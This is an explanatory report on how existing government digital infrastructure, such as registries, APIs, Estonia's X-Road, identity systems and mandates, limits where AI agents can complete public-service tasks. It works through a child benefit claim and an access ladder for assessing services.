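# How a state's existing digital infrastructure determines where AI agents can act on their own

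## What an AI agent needs from government computer systems

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans a series of steps and uses other computer systems to complete a task. For example, a chatbot can tell a parent which benefit form to fill in, while an agent can fill in the form, submit it and check two weeks later whether the money has arrived. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agents more broadly, as any system built on a language model that has some autonomy and access to tools, which includes an ordinary chatbot that can search the web. The narrower definition suits government better because the difficulties start when software has to change something in an official system rather than just describe it.

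To finish an official task, an agent has to reach the right records, prove whom it acts for, submit the request and change the result. Most of the systems it uses to do this were designed for people. Some of the people who built digital governments argue that these older systems determine where agents can work. Others point to law, politics, or the ability of agents to use websites much as people do. People who decide where an agent may act need to know which explanation is right so they can choose whether to work on databases, statutes or neither.

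### One benefit claim in three kinds of state

Take a parent who claims child benefit after a birth. The rules differ from country to country, so treat this as an illustration and not as any one country's scheme. Somebody has to find out whether the family qualifies, prove who is claiming, supply evidence of the birth and of where the family lives, and submit the claim. Then somebody has to decide it and pay it. Leaving aside for the moment what the law permits, an agent could complete these steps:

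| Step | Paper office | Web portal | Databases open to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the family qualifies | Roughly, from published rules | Roughly, from published rules | Yes, against the family's own records |
| Prove who is claiming | No | No: the parent logs in | Only if the identity system handles delegation |
| Supply evidence | No | Partly: it can upload what the parent provides | Yes |
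| Submit the claim | No: it drafts, the parent signs | Often, by operating the form | Yes, if the agency accepts claims from software |
| Decide the claim | No | No: an official works from the form | Yes, if the agency's own agent has access |
| Pay | No | No | Yes, if the payment system is connected |

When a government office runs on paper, an AI agent can prepare documents, but a person has to deliver them. A parent still has to carry a birth certificate from one counter to another. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) describes citizens in many countries as messengers between institutions. Drafting alone can still have large effects. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand for a government service to AI. In almost all of them, a language model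 wrote the text and a person did everything else by hand. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

With a web portal, the parent logs in, types the child's details and uploads a scan of the certificate instead of going to a counter. An agent that can read pages and click buttons could do much of the typing, but the login verifies only the parent's identity. The receiving system, meaning the government system that accepts or refuses the request, may be unable to tell whether the parent or the agent filled in the form. An official may still open the scan and check it by eye. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on AI agents in government, calls this survival of the paper process in digital form the "PDFication" of bureaucracy.

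The third state keeps its facts in registries, such as the population register and the land register, which are official databases whose entries have legal effect. Each registry has an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. The benefit agency's software sends the child's identity number to the population register and gets back a date of birth and the parents' names. A second request confirms the address. Nobody uploads a certificate, because the certificate's contents came from the register. When many registries have to query each other, a state may run a data exchange layer (shared software and rules for such requests), such as Estonia's X-Road.

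Read access lets an agent retrieve records, which is enough to establish that the family qualifies. To lodge the claim, correct the bank account or record a decision, the agent also needs write access, which lets it create or change records. These permissions, together with the websites the agent can operate, determine its action space, which is the set of actions it is technically able to take in a given set of systems. The action space may include actions the agent has no right to take, such as redirecting the parent's payments to another account.

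Much of the third state's infrastructure also serves other purposes. International IDEA's *The Case for a Democracy Stack* (2026) describes digital public infrastructure as shared foundations for many services, usually identity verification, payments and data exchange, though it notes that the definition is still disputed. Each of these three functions corresponds to a step in the benefit claim. Even in a well-equipped state, an agent is most likely to get stuck at the identity step because, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity framework yet verifies an AI agent or ties its actions to the authority of the person it serves.

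AI agents may turn out to be most useful where the digital infrastructure is weakest. When the registries are connected and the case is simple, a parent may not need an agent at all, because a new entry in the population register can automatically trigger an offer of benefit or the payment itself. Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that today's proactive services mostly run on triggers of this sort. They see the value of agents in cases that nobody designed for, such as a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth outside her home jurisdiction and has insecure housing and urgent medical needs. But her records are probably scattered across a foreign registry, a hospital and a landlord's files.

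### Whose agent it is

In the benefit claim, an agent could work for either the agency or the parent. An agent working for the agency operates under the agency's legal powers and through its internal connections. It might check the registers, prepare a decision or, if the law allows, make it. An agent working for the parent connects from outside and should be able to do no more than the parent could. It also has to show that the parent authorised it. The same applies to a company's agent that files tax returns or renews licences.

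An agency's agent and a citizen's agent pose different problems for whoever runs the receiving system. A state can connect its own agencies very well yet give citizens' software no way to connect. An agency's agent can then work well, while a citizen's agent has to fill in web forms. A claim that agents can act in a country is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose agents. Ilves and colleagues expect governments to build some agents while companies such as OpenAI, Google and Apple supply others. They leave open whether a state should treat a personal agent as a kind of browser or build services for it to use directly.

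### From #KrattAI to the Agentic State

The idea that good digital infrastructure prepares a state for agents predates the current generation of AI models. In February 2020, Estonia published a vision paper on #KrattAI by the country's chief information, data and technology officers, according to *Estonia Is Developing a Voice Assistant for Government Services* (2020). In Estonian myth, a kratt is a servant made of hay or old household goods. ComplexDiscovery's *What is Kratt?* reproduces text describing a network of public and private AI applications that would work as "a single, united channel" to public services for the user.

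The proposal explicitly relied on Estonia's existing digital infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Estonia to give citizens Alexa-like access to public services* explained that the assistant could find the information it needed because the government had put its services online, and that birth registration would run automatically once the parent had proved their identity. Siim Sikkut, then the government's chief information officer, said the project was still at the conceptual stage.

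Bürokratt, a government assistant, came next. In an early account, *Our Vision Of How The Government Should Function*, Flood expected it to handle applications for family benefits, among many other tasks. Interoperable Europe's *Government Virtual Assistant Bürokratt* describes something more modest, a network of chatbots on public authorities' websites. As late as June 2026, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) called agentic systems in government "still in their infancy" and Bürokratt an early vision of one, with an upgrade under way to let it query the state's data. Estonia had connected registries throughout those years, but they did not produce agents by themselves. This suggests that agents may need such infrastructure, but that it is not enough to bring them about.

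Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, was the lead author of the May 2025 white paper, published by the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin. Its technology chapter presents Estonia's X-Road, the India Stack and Ukraine's platform of registers as models. According to the chapter, most governments are about a decade away from good practice even by the standards that applied before agents, and APIs for identity, payments and messaging are so rare that work across agencies needs custom workarounds. Its list of what agents will require includes credentials that specify who may act for whom, payment systems that software can instruct, and a machine-readable directory of every API.

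An earlier chapter of the same paper appears to contradict this, saying that agents can repair broken office processes "without the need to achieve perfect data integration" because they can read scanned documents, free-text case notes and inconsistent databases. Both claims can be true, since reading a messy file is much easier than making a legally valid change in someone else's system. But the paper does not say how much infrastructure an agent can do without, which is what an official with a limited budget would most want to know.

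A longer version came out at the Tallinn Digital Summit on 9 October 2025. According to *The Agentic State*, ComplexDiscovery's report on the launch, Ilves and Kilian led more than 20 contributors, and the paper divides government into six layers where agents do visible work and six that make that work possible, including data, technical infrastructure and the governance of agents.

These papers are advocacy, and mostly open about it. The May version describes itself as a starting point for discussion, acknowledges that it is relatively optimistic about the technology's reliability, and leaves out AI safety and regulation. The October version warns that the window for choice is "narrower than many government leaders recognize". The initiative's home page calls The Agentic State "a global action platform helping public leaders move ambitiously". Mykhailo Fedorov, the Ukrainian minister whom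 Ilves was advising, contributed to the October paper, which cites Ukraine's own agent, Diia.AI, as evidence that the idea works. None of this makes the argument wrong. The people who wrote the papers know these systems from the inside, but they also have a stake in other governments wanting them.

### The claim and its rivals

The subtitle of *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, August 2026) calls Estonia's identity system "almost accidentally" ready for AI agents. The essay presents the country's plan for agent identities as a modest extension of arrangements that already let one person act for another. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes a project to let software deal with government systems automatically. It similarly lists the electronic identity, the data exchange layer and the existing service for managing representation as the project's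 base.

The general claim is that infrastructure built before AI agents determines where they can act. In its weak form, this is almost a truism, because no agent can call an API that does not exist. The version worth testing is that you can predict which tasks agents will complete in a state from its registries, identity system and data exchange, and that little a government does now will change that prediction for years. This stronger version could well be false, and there are three rival explanations.

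One requirement is legal authority. A benefit agency's database might accept a decision from software even though the law requires an official to make it. The decision would then be in the agent's action space, but the agent would not be allowed to make it. Ilves and colleagues themselves ask at what point an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act. If the law determines what agents may do, they will be allowed to do different things in two services that have identical interfaces but different statutes.

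Political choice is another explanation for where agents can act on their own. In *The agentic state*, Ionan argues that the most advanced digital governments may now be the least prepared, because they have habits and structures to unlearn. She draws less on data than on her experience as Ukraine's deputy minister for digital transformation for six years, and Ukraine had built digital systems of its own by then. Politics is also hard to separate from infrastructure, since every registry began as a budget decision. Speed is the useful test, because if a government can open its services to agents within a year or so of deciding to, the decision explains more than the infrastructure it already had.

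The remaining alternative to an API is for the agent to operate the website itself. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign of this yet in their 84 cases, but Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, tested the ability directly by sending agents to find the official service for obtaining a birth certificate in 166 countries. Some agents read the pages' underlying code and others worked from screenshots. The United Nations' e-government index explained 69% of the differences between countries in how well chatbots could describe public services, but only 24% of the differences in how far the code-reading agents got and 27% for those using screenshots.

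Estonia came first on the overall score, as the infrastructure claim would predict. The score gives the agents two thirds of the weight and the chatbots one third. India came 43rd and Albania 62nd, and Ukraine does not appear in the ranking. Uzbekistan came ninth, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did much worse than their digital development suggested. Jordan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how governments engineer their portals, which governments can change now. This explanation gives more weight to present choices than to inherited systems. It does not come from opponents of the infrastructure argument, since Peixoto worked on the May 2025 paper, and Ilves and Kilian are among the study's contributors.

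It is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, though. The United Nations index measures digital government broadly and may reveal little about whether a country's registries accept requests from software. The agents also scored their own attempts, with a second model checking the logs. By design, the agents stopped when a service asked for a login, which is where the parent's benefit claim would have begun.

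## Listing what an agent can reach, service by service

To find out what an agent could do after the login, somebody has to go through one service step by step and record what each computer system behind it accepts from software, because a national ranking does not include this detail. Two steps of the same benefit claim may run on systems from different decades, so the assessment has to cover each step separately rather than the service or country as a whole.

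### The access ladder

The six levels of this access ladder are enough to describe what software can do at a given step. The ladder is a working scale, not a published standard, and an office can adapt it to its own services.

| Level | What software can do | In the child benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: paper or counter only | The parent collects a stamped birth certificate |
| 1 | Operate a web form made for people | The agent types into the claim page once the parent has logged in |
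| 2 | Read records through an API | The agent retrieves the child's date of birth |
| 3 | Prepare a draft that a person must confirm | The completed claim waits for the parent's signature |
| 4 | Submit, with the same legal effect as a person's filing | The agency issues a receipt and has to respond |
| 5 | Decide or pay | Software records the award or orders the payment |

Higher levels cover actions with greater consequences, but a system can offer a high level without offering a lower one. A tax office might accept returns from accounting software (level 4) but not let that software read the taxpayer's file (level 2). The inventory should note this gap, because an agent that cannot read the file cannot check what it is about to submit. At level 1, an agent that operates a web page as a person would may well be able to submit the form, but the agency has never agreed to accept submissions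 from software there, and a redesign of the page could suddenly stop the agent from working.

### Taking the inventory

1. Choose one service and one typical case, and follow it from the event that starts it to the payment or document that ends it. Write down every point at which somebody reads a record, changes one or makes a decision, including those in the back office.
2. For each step, name the computer system and the office that controls it.
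3. Decide whose agent would take the step. Where both the agency's agent and the citizen's agent could, give each its own row.
4. Write down the level the step needs and the level it has. Checking a record needs level 2, lodging a claim level 4 and awarding a benefit level 5.
5. Ask the system's owner to demonstrate the level with a real request on a test record, and keep the response and the date. Documentation may describe an interface that the office never switched on.
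6. Where the level is high enough, check identity, authority, law and correction (the conditions set out below), and cite the rule or technical document that settles each.
7. Name whatever stops the agent, who could change it, and how long the change would take.

The time estimates help to show whether inherited systems or political choices limit what the agent can do. Replacing an old register might take five years, for example, while a ministerial order might take three months.

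Mistakes in an inventory tend to overstate what an agent can reach. For example, it is easy to count a portal page as an API. GovStack, an international initiative that writes specifications for reusable government software, describes the digital front end as "often just a facade for manual work" in *The Strategic Shift to Agent-Based Infrastructure*. A claim form on a modern website may produce an email that an official retypes into a database from the 1990s. In that case, the form is at level 1 and the next step is at level 0.

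A read interface does not give an agent permission to act, though people also confuse the two. In January 2026 the US Government Publishing Office opened a public server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The Inter-American Development Bank reports that agents can now access the official repository of federal information directly, and the office described the server as a universal API for agents. The server is at level 2 on the ladder because agents can use it to look up federal documents but not to file anything. Other MCP servers do let agents change records, so a server's use of MCP does not determine its level.

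Similarly, a country can have a national data exchange that many of its public institutions haven't joined. OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) covers 36 member countries, excluding Germany and the United States. More than 80% of them have both a government-wide system for sharing data and one for digital notifications, but on average only 63% of public institutions have connected to their country's data exchange. If those connections were random, all three institutions needed for a service would be connected about a quarter of the time (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.25). The real figure is probably higher because governments tend to connect the busiest registers first, but the existence of a data exchange still doesn't show whether the institution needed for a particular step is connected.

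### Five conditions for acting alone

Access is only one of the things an agent needs. It can complete a step without a person only if all of these hold:

- The step is reachable, meaning that the level available is at least the level needed.
- The receiving system can identify the agent's principal, which is the person or body it acts for.
- The principal has authorised the action. For a citizen's agent this usually calls for a mandate, a machine-readable record of who may act for whom, in what matters and until when. The mandate's scope is the specific actions and data it covers.
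- The law lets the step take effect without a human decision.
- Somebody can find an error and correct it.

An agent's working level is the lowest of the levels that the five conditions would each support. Suppose that a claims interface accepts submissions (4), the identity system can recognise the parent behind the agent for a submission (4), the parent's mandate allows only reading (2), the law would permit even an automated decision (5), and the agency can withdraw a mistaken claim (4). The agent's working level is 2, so it cannot prepare even a draft, although the five levels average 3.8. A mandate that also allowed submissions would raise the working level to 4, but rebuilding the interface to support level 5 would leave it at 2.

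The conditions can trade off against each other in how strong each safeguard has to be. An agency that can easily reverse a payment might reasonably accept weaker proof of who asked for it, and a sensible agency will ask for less proof before it sends a reminder than before it changes a bank account. But strength in one condition can't make up for another that fails outright. An agency that cannot tell whose claim it has received does not know whom to refund, however good its refund procedure is.

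The condition about errors requires the most judgement. Few mistakes can be fully reversed. A family that gets its money three months late, for example, may already have missed the rent. Whoever fills in the inventory has to say what counts as an adequate correction and how soon it must be made.

### One claim in two invented states

Arvenia and Belmora are imaginary states. Arvenia has spent heavily on digital government, and software there has at least as much access as in Belmora at every step of a child benefit claim. The parent's agent checks eligibility, proves the parent's identity and submits the claim. The agency's agent fetches the birth record, decides the claim and pays the benefit.

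| Step and level needed | Arvenia | Belmora |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the family qualifies (2) | Level 2: agent finishes | Level 2: agent finishes |
| Prove who is claiming (4) | Level 4, but the agent's certificate names only the software company | Level 4: agent finishes |
| Supply evidence of the birth (2) | Level 2: agent finishes | Level 0: hospitals register births on paper |
| Submit the claim (4) | Level 4, but the parent's consent covers only reading | Level 4: agent finishes |
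| Decide the claim (5) | Level 5, but the statute requires an official | Level 3: software can only draft the decision |
| Pay (5) | Level 5, but the agency has no way to recover a wrong payment | Level 5: agent finishes |
| Steps within reach | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Steps an agent can finish | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Agents can reach more in Arvenia but finish less. Because the numbers are invented, they show only that agents can finish less where they reach more, not that this happens often. Infrastructure is still partly to blame, since Arvenia's certificates are part of its identity system and a better design would have named the parent. But engineering work on the registers would not fix the statute or the missing recovery procedure.

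If Arvenia's government reissued the certificates so that they named the parent, the agent could prove who is claiming, but it still could not submit the claim because the consent covers only reading. Readers of an inventory that stopped at the first obstacle would wrongly expect this repair to let the agent complete two more steps instead of one.

Neither state completes a claim without people, so the count of finished steps can mislead by itself. In Belmora, the agent must wait while a person fetches the birth certificate, and again while a person signs the decision. In Arvenia, people take over at four of the six steps. Counting these interruptions gives a better idea of how much work the agent saves. For each interruption, GovStack's *Roadmap Recommendations* has the agent save its work, open a ticket in the officials' case system with the reason for stopping, and stay dormant until an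 official answers.

### GovStack's checklist

GovStack's AI-readiness guide describes what a government system should offer to agents, and is far more detailed than the ladder about what makes an interface usable. GovStack's *Technical Step-by-Step Implementation Guide* recommends that agencies describe every API in OpenAPI 3.1, a standard machine-readable format. Fields with a limited set of answers should offer a fixed list, so that an agent cannot invent a status such as "Partially_OK" when the only valid values are success and failure. Error messages should identify the field that caused the problem. An agent told that a phone number has the wrong format can fix it and retry, but it may guess if it receives only "request failed".

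If the connection drops just after an agent lodges a claim, the agent may not know whether the claim arrived, and sending it again could create two claims or even two payments. GovStack's *Architecture* addresses this through idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. It notes that the type of web request commonly used to create a record is not idempotent unless designers make it so. An inventory should therefore record whether a level 4 interface handles repeated requests without creating duplicates.

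For identity and authority, GovStack's *The Governance Model* calls for a token that links the citizen who owns the data, the agent, the permitted actions and a strict validity period. Arvenia's certificate would not meet this requirement. The same document sorts services into three tiers of risk. Agents can freely answer questions about bus timetables. Address changes need strong authentication of the person delegating. For welfare grants, visas and tax audits, the process must stop so that a person can review the result before it takes effect.

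Under that rule, neither imaginary state could let an agent award child benefit, even if its own law allowed it. The rule seems too restrictive for a benefit with simple criteria and clean records. It also classifies the whole service by its riskiest step, although fetching a birth record is no more dangerous for a welfare grant than for a library card. The tiers work better when an office applies them to each row of an inventory.

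GovStack's *The Goals* says that "a system either supports safe automation or it does not", whereas the ladder has several levels. A yes-or-no test is right for approving a particular action, and the five conditions work the same way. But it leaves out information that is useful for planning, because an agent that prepares a draft for signature at level 3 may save most of the typing without being ready to act alone.

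Parts of the guide count against the strong version of the claim about inherited systems, though they do not settle the argument. Its technical steps include an adapter, a small program that translates between an old database and a modern API, which would let agents connect to a decades-old database without replacing it. If adapters work as described, a government can raise its level on the ladder much faster than it can replace its registers. But an adapter cannot supply records that exist only on paper. GovStack's *Conclusion* describes readiness as "10% technology and 90% organizational change" and blames agencies that hoard data out of caution. The percentages are rhetoric, since the document offers no data for them, but they are telling in a technical standard written by engineers.

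### What the country comparisons can show

If existing infrastructure determines where agents can act, agents should complete more tasks in countries that have more of it. Testing this properly requires measuring, across many countries, what software can do in each country's services and which tasks agents have completed there. The main international datasets contain neither measurement.

The United Nations released the newest survey on 19 November 2026. It covers 194 countries, and the average score on its index rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The index combines online services, telecommunications and human capital, so a country can rise in the ranking without giving software access to any of its registers. According to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap*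 (2026), South Korea rose from fourth place in 2024 to first despite a weaker score for online services. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both ranked in the top ten, although they did poorly in Jordan and colleagues' test.

The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) is closer to the subject because it covers core government systems. The *WB GTMI 2025 Launch Event Presentation* (2025) lists 17 indicators for those systems, 9 for service delivery, 6 for citizen engagement and 16 for enablers, which include strategies, laws and skills. The index is the average of the four areas, so a good strategy can offset a closed register in the score. Of the 197 economies, 158 reported their own data, and the World Bank used public data for the other 39. The calculation also uses all three components of the UN index, so any agreement between the two rankings is partly due to this overlap.

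University College London's DPI Map records countries' digital public infrastructure. It counts a country as having a data exchange system if the system is active and designed to exchange data across sectors. The map lists 103 countries with a qualifying data exchange system, 97 with a qualifying payment system and 64 with a qualifying digital identity, figures that Mastercard's *DPI next phase* repeats. Meeting the criteria does not show whether a system allows write access. Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025), from the map's team, caution in *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report* that current measures do not give a full picture of how systems function in practice. DPI Map's *Session 7* (2026) calls data exchange the hardest of the three systems to measure.

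Figures on AI use are no better suited to the test. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 countries, so this measure cannot distinguish countries with good infrastructure from those without. The figure also covers any kind of AI, and the chapter warns that pilots with little potential to scale are proliferating. An earlier OECD study analysed 200 uses of AI across 11 government functions, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. Such a collection shows what governments with AI projects did, but it has no comparison group of governments that tried and failed because they lacked an API.

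Plans for agents are ahead of all this. *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, cites a Capgemini survey of 350 public-sector organisations, in which 90% planned to explore or deploy agentic AI within two to three years. That figure may overstate their commitment, because "explore" can mean as little as holding a workshop and Capgemini has an interest in the market. The report also scores 70 government functions and finds that half combine significant potential with manageable complexity. It presents the scores as global baselines that depend on local infrastructure, regulation and culture. They can help an office choose which service to inventory first, but the office still has to do the inventory.

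The OECD data suggest that governments have built connections faster than safeguards. At least 80% of members have a data-sharing system, but only 39% require a risk assessment before they deploy AI, and just under a third audit it afterwards, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD warns ‘institutional incoherence’ is undermining members’ digital ambitions*. This gap makes Arvenia look less far-fetched, though the comparison is loose, because an audit of AI in general is not the same as a procedure for correcting an agent's mistakes.

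Even a strong correlation between digital infrastructure and the use of agents would not show that one causes the other. Wealth could explain both, since rich countries can afford registers and AI projects, and the World Bank summary in The Living Library's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* reports a widening gap between higher-income and lower-income economies. Administrative capacity could also explain both. Jain analysed the DPI Map's data on 211 countries and found that those with stronger bureaucracies are more likely to get digital infrastructure built, but states that the study cannot establish causality. A capable civil service would probably also write better mandates, change statutes sooner and correct errors faster, so a well-run country with mediocre registers might still overtake a badly run neighbour with excellent ones.

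Comparing services within one country would avoid much of this problem. A tax office and a benefits agency in the same state share its wealth, its constitution and, roughly, its civil service, but the tax office may accept submissions from software while the benefits agency takes only web forms. If agents finish more steps at the tax office, access becomes a more likely explanation, provided tax law isn't also more permissive. Comparing the same service before and after it opens an API, with the law unchanged, would be better still. Dated inventories would supply these observations.

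## Estonia and Ukraine: registries connected by a data exchange layer

Estonia's registries have exchanged data through one shared layer, X-Road, since 2001. Ukraine built a layer on the same model, Trembita, in the late 2010s. If existing infrastructure determines where agents can act, Estonia should be well ahead of Ukraine.

A scandal in September 1996 partly shaped the design of X-Road, which Estonians call X-tee. Estonian television showed an illegal database, built by the hacker Imre Perli, that could be searched by name for home addresses and revealed the prime minister's financial obligations. Estonia has tried to avoid centralised databases ever since, according to *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a plain-language guide for organisations about to join. X-Road's designers left each register with the office that ran it and built a secure way for the registers to query each other.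 Their pilot connected three databases in 2000.

### One query, step by step

Suppose that the agency paying child benefit needs a family's registered address. The agency has already joined X-Road, and the population register has agreed to serve it. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which Estonia and Finland founded in 2017, develops the software and documents each stage of the exchange. In outline:

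1. The agency's case system sends a request to the agency's own security server, a gateway that stands between the agency's systems and everyone else's. As the European Commission's *X-Road* explains, members' information systems never exchange data directly.
2. The security server looks up the address of the population register's security server. A central server supplies the list of members and of trusted certificate authorities, but the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which reviewed X-Road in July 2026, notes that it never stores or processes the data that members exchange.
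3. The two security servers open an encrypted connection and check each other's authentication certificates. Each server also has to show that its certificates are still valid. It gets this proof from the authority that issued them and attaches it to the exchange, as NIIS's *How Is the OCSP Responder Service Used in X-Road?* describes, so a server with a revoked certificate cannot take part.
4. The agency's server signs the request with the agency's signing certificate and sends it.
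5. The register's server verifies the signature and consults the register's access list. If the register has not given this system access to this service, the exchange fails. Under NIIS's *X-Road Member Communication Use Case Model*, the agency's system then receives an error message and the process ends.
6. If the list allows the request, the server passes it to the population register, which looks up the address.
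7. The register's server signs the reply and returns it by the same route. Both sides log the exchange with a timestamp, which makes it hard for either to deny later that it took place.

None of these steps identifies a person. The signing certificate belongs to an organisation, the authentication certificate belongs to a server, and the access list usually names an information system. However, Veldre mentions that some data owners may require every request to include the personal number of whoever started it, or require the requesting organisation to prove that person's identity first.

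An AI agent running inside the agency's case system would use the agency's certificates. Unless the population register requires extra information, it cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those started by an official or sent every night by a script. The agency can therefore introduce an agent without any changes to the registers. This gives the register's operator some reason for concern, because it agreed to serve a case system operated by officials and may now be serving an agent that chooses its own next step.

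### Access by agreement

Joining X-Road does not give a member access to any register, because each provider owns its data and decides who may use it. NIIS explains that when a provider publishes a service, other members do not automatically gain access to it.

Veldre illustrates the work involved using the example of a municipality that wants to return stray cats to their owners. The municipality signs a contract with RIA, which runs the exchange, then makes an agreement with the pet register and estimates how many requests it will send each day. To use the population register, it must provide a similar estimate and show that it needs personal data to perform a public task. Finally, it must install the servers and software or pay somebody else to do it. An AI agent might help with the paperwork and programming, but it cannot approve the municipality's access to the population register.

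Practice has been looser than this suggests. In an earlier audit, Estonia's National Audit Office, Riigikontroll, found that some institutions signed no data-use agreements and that only a few members checked whether others kept to theirs. It also found risks of unauthorised access or changes. Agents make these weaknesses more pressing, because a badly instructed agent can repeat an unjustified query far faster than an official would.

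X-Road suits agents well in one respect, because members can only call services that a provider has built in advance, each with a fixed template. They cannot send free-form questions, such as a request for every black cat on a certain street. An agent can therefore use only the services that providers have opened to its organisation's systems, and it cannot reach others by rewording a request. It can still misuse a service it has, for instance by looking up the wrong family.

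X-Road carries two styles of message, SOAP and the generally newer REST, and NIIS's *X-Road Message Transport Protocol* requires the systems at both ends to use the same one. An agent whose tools produce REST requests therefore cannot call a SOAP service unless the agency adds an adapter of the kind GovStack recommends.

### Who uses the exchange

Two recent counts indicate X-Road's size. One comes from the software company Nortal, which analysed the public logs for its *Introduction* and companion pages. The other comes from RIA's monthly factsheet, which the National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer* reproduces.

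| | Nortal's analysis | RIA's factsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2025 to May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Queries | 3.87 billion | 374.9 million |
| Average per day | 21.27 million | About 12.1 million |
| Connected organisations | 1,083 | 1,000 |
| Government bodies among them | 261 | 251 |

The daily figures are too far apart to treat as the same measurement. July is a holiday month in Estonia, and the two counts may also define a query differently. Nortal used AI to help produce its analysis and warns that it may contain errors. Still, both counts work out to several billion queries a year, as Ilves says.

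Ilves adds that the "overwhelming majority" of these queries are machine-to-machine, without giving a percentage. In a sense all of them are, since people connect to X-Road only through an information system. The more important measure for agents is how often software starts a query without an official having clicked anything. The closest evidence is Nortal's breakdown of the business register, which attributes 96.2% of calls to public-sector bodies and describes them as running automatically in the background. But the logs count calls by organisation and service, so they are a poor guide to whether a person started a particular call. Nortal's *Methodology & limits* also notes that the logs cannot show whether a request was authorised or on what legal basis.

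According to Nortal's *Facts & Figures*, 67.1% of calls on the data exchange layer are from one government body to another, and the state provides the data in 90.2%. Companies querying the state account for 12.7%, but many of these are public hospitals. Private businesses account for only about 4.6%.

An agency's agent would join many similar callers on X-Road, but a parent's agent would have no obvious place there. Veldre says X-Road is for institutions and organisations, not individuals at home. A company that sells personal agents could apply for membership, as any legal entity can. It would still need the population register's agreement, and helping customers with paperwork is a weaker reason for access than carrying out a public task.

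These billions of queries are partly the result of Estonian law, which forbids an agency from asking a citizen for data that another agency already holds. Agencies have had to fetch it from each other instead. The National Capability Benchmark calls this rule the part that makes the system effective, and the hardest part to pass into law. If this is right, the infrastructure that agents inherit in Estonia is partly the product of a statute, and a country that copied the software without the rule might build a good exchange that few agencies use.

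### Reading, writing and deciding

Many X-Road services only return data. Gambling operators, for example, must check a state list of people with a gambling restriction before each login or game. This is level 2 on the access ladder, because the operator's software can check whether a customer is on the list but cannot add or remove names.

Other services accept submissions. Nortal describes a customs system that receives companies' declarations over X-Road, which puts it at level 4. Veldre says that users can update data as well as read it, and X-Road carries both kinds of request in the same way. Recording the level of every service in the country would take a long time, since RIA counts 3,785 of them, but doing so for the services behind a single benefit would be manageable.

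Write access to a register does not give anyone the right to make an official decision, as in Arvenia, where the law reserved the decision for an official. *Estonia* (2026), an article on AI in the country's administration, reports that Estonian courts have already heard cases about whether AI made a decision and whether the law allowed it. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court described AI as a computer's ability to imitate human mental activity, including thinking, learning, planning and creativity. An agent that plans its own steps might fit that description, but a program that compares a child's age with a limit hardly would, so two programs with the same X-Road access could face different legal questions.

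### Bürokratt and the automatic family benefit

Little of this access has reached the public through AI. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025, updated November 2026) reports that 22 public-sector service environments were using Bürokratt, Estonia's government assistant, in March 2026. The initiative's stated aim is to provide all of the government's e-services, which Interoperable Europe puts at about 3,000.

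Some descriptions say that people can use Bürokratt to access services as well as information. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in June 2026, says more specifically that the assistant helps citizens find information about services and passes them to a customer service representative when it cannot help them. According to the OECD entry, the initiative tracks how often people contact institutions and how many questions get correct answers. These measures also fit a service that provides information. An agent that completed claims would need others, such as how many claims were decided correctly.

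Apolitical's *Bürokratt* explains that the agencies' earlier chatbots each needed their own fixed set of questions and answers, which staff had to update by hand. Bürokratt's shared network spares the agencies much of that work. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'* reports that personalised agents were on the roadmap from 2026. The OECD entry attributes the slow pace to high standards for security and reliability, and to a public that already has good digital services and expects new ones to be at least as good.

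Estonia has automated family benefits much further without using an AI agent. Since 2019 most Estonian parents have not had to apply for them. When a birth appears in the population register, the Social Insurance Board's system works out which benefits the family can receive and sends the parents an offer. Payments begin after a parent logs in and confirms the details, including the bank account. The software reads the records (level 2), prepares a proposal for a person to confirm (level 3) and arranges the payment (level 5), all by fixed rules.

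Good digital infrastructure may not lead states to use AI agents, because the conditions that would let an agent act safely are very close to those that make it unnecessary. Where records are clean, interfaces are reliable and rules are clear, ordinary automation can do the job. It is cheaper to run and easier to test than an agent, and the same facts produce the same result every time.

A hypothetical example shows how little room an agent can have to improve on fixed rules. If the rules correctly handle 950 of every 1,000 births, an agent can improve on them in at most 50 cases. If 30 of those are difficult because a foreign birth record or custody document is missing from the Estonian registers, the agent may handle them no better than the existing software, leaving 20 cases where it could help. If the agency instead gave all 1,000 cases to an agent with a 1% error rate, it could expect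 about ten mistakes, most of them in cases the rules would have handled correctly.

Ilves and colleagues expect agents to show their value in cases that nobody designed for. But on X-Road, an agent could only call services that providers had already opened to its organisation, and access is harder to justify for unforeseen purposes than for a defined benefit. The mother in their example, who gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, would face the same difficulty. Two countries can link their X-Road systems so that members can use each other's services, but each link needs its own agreements and does not extend to either country's other partners.

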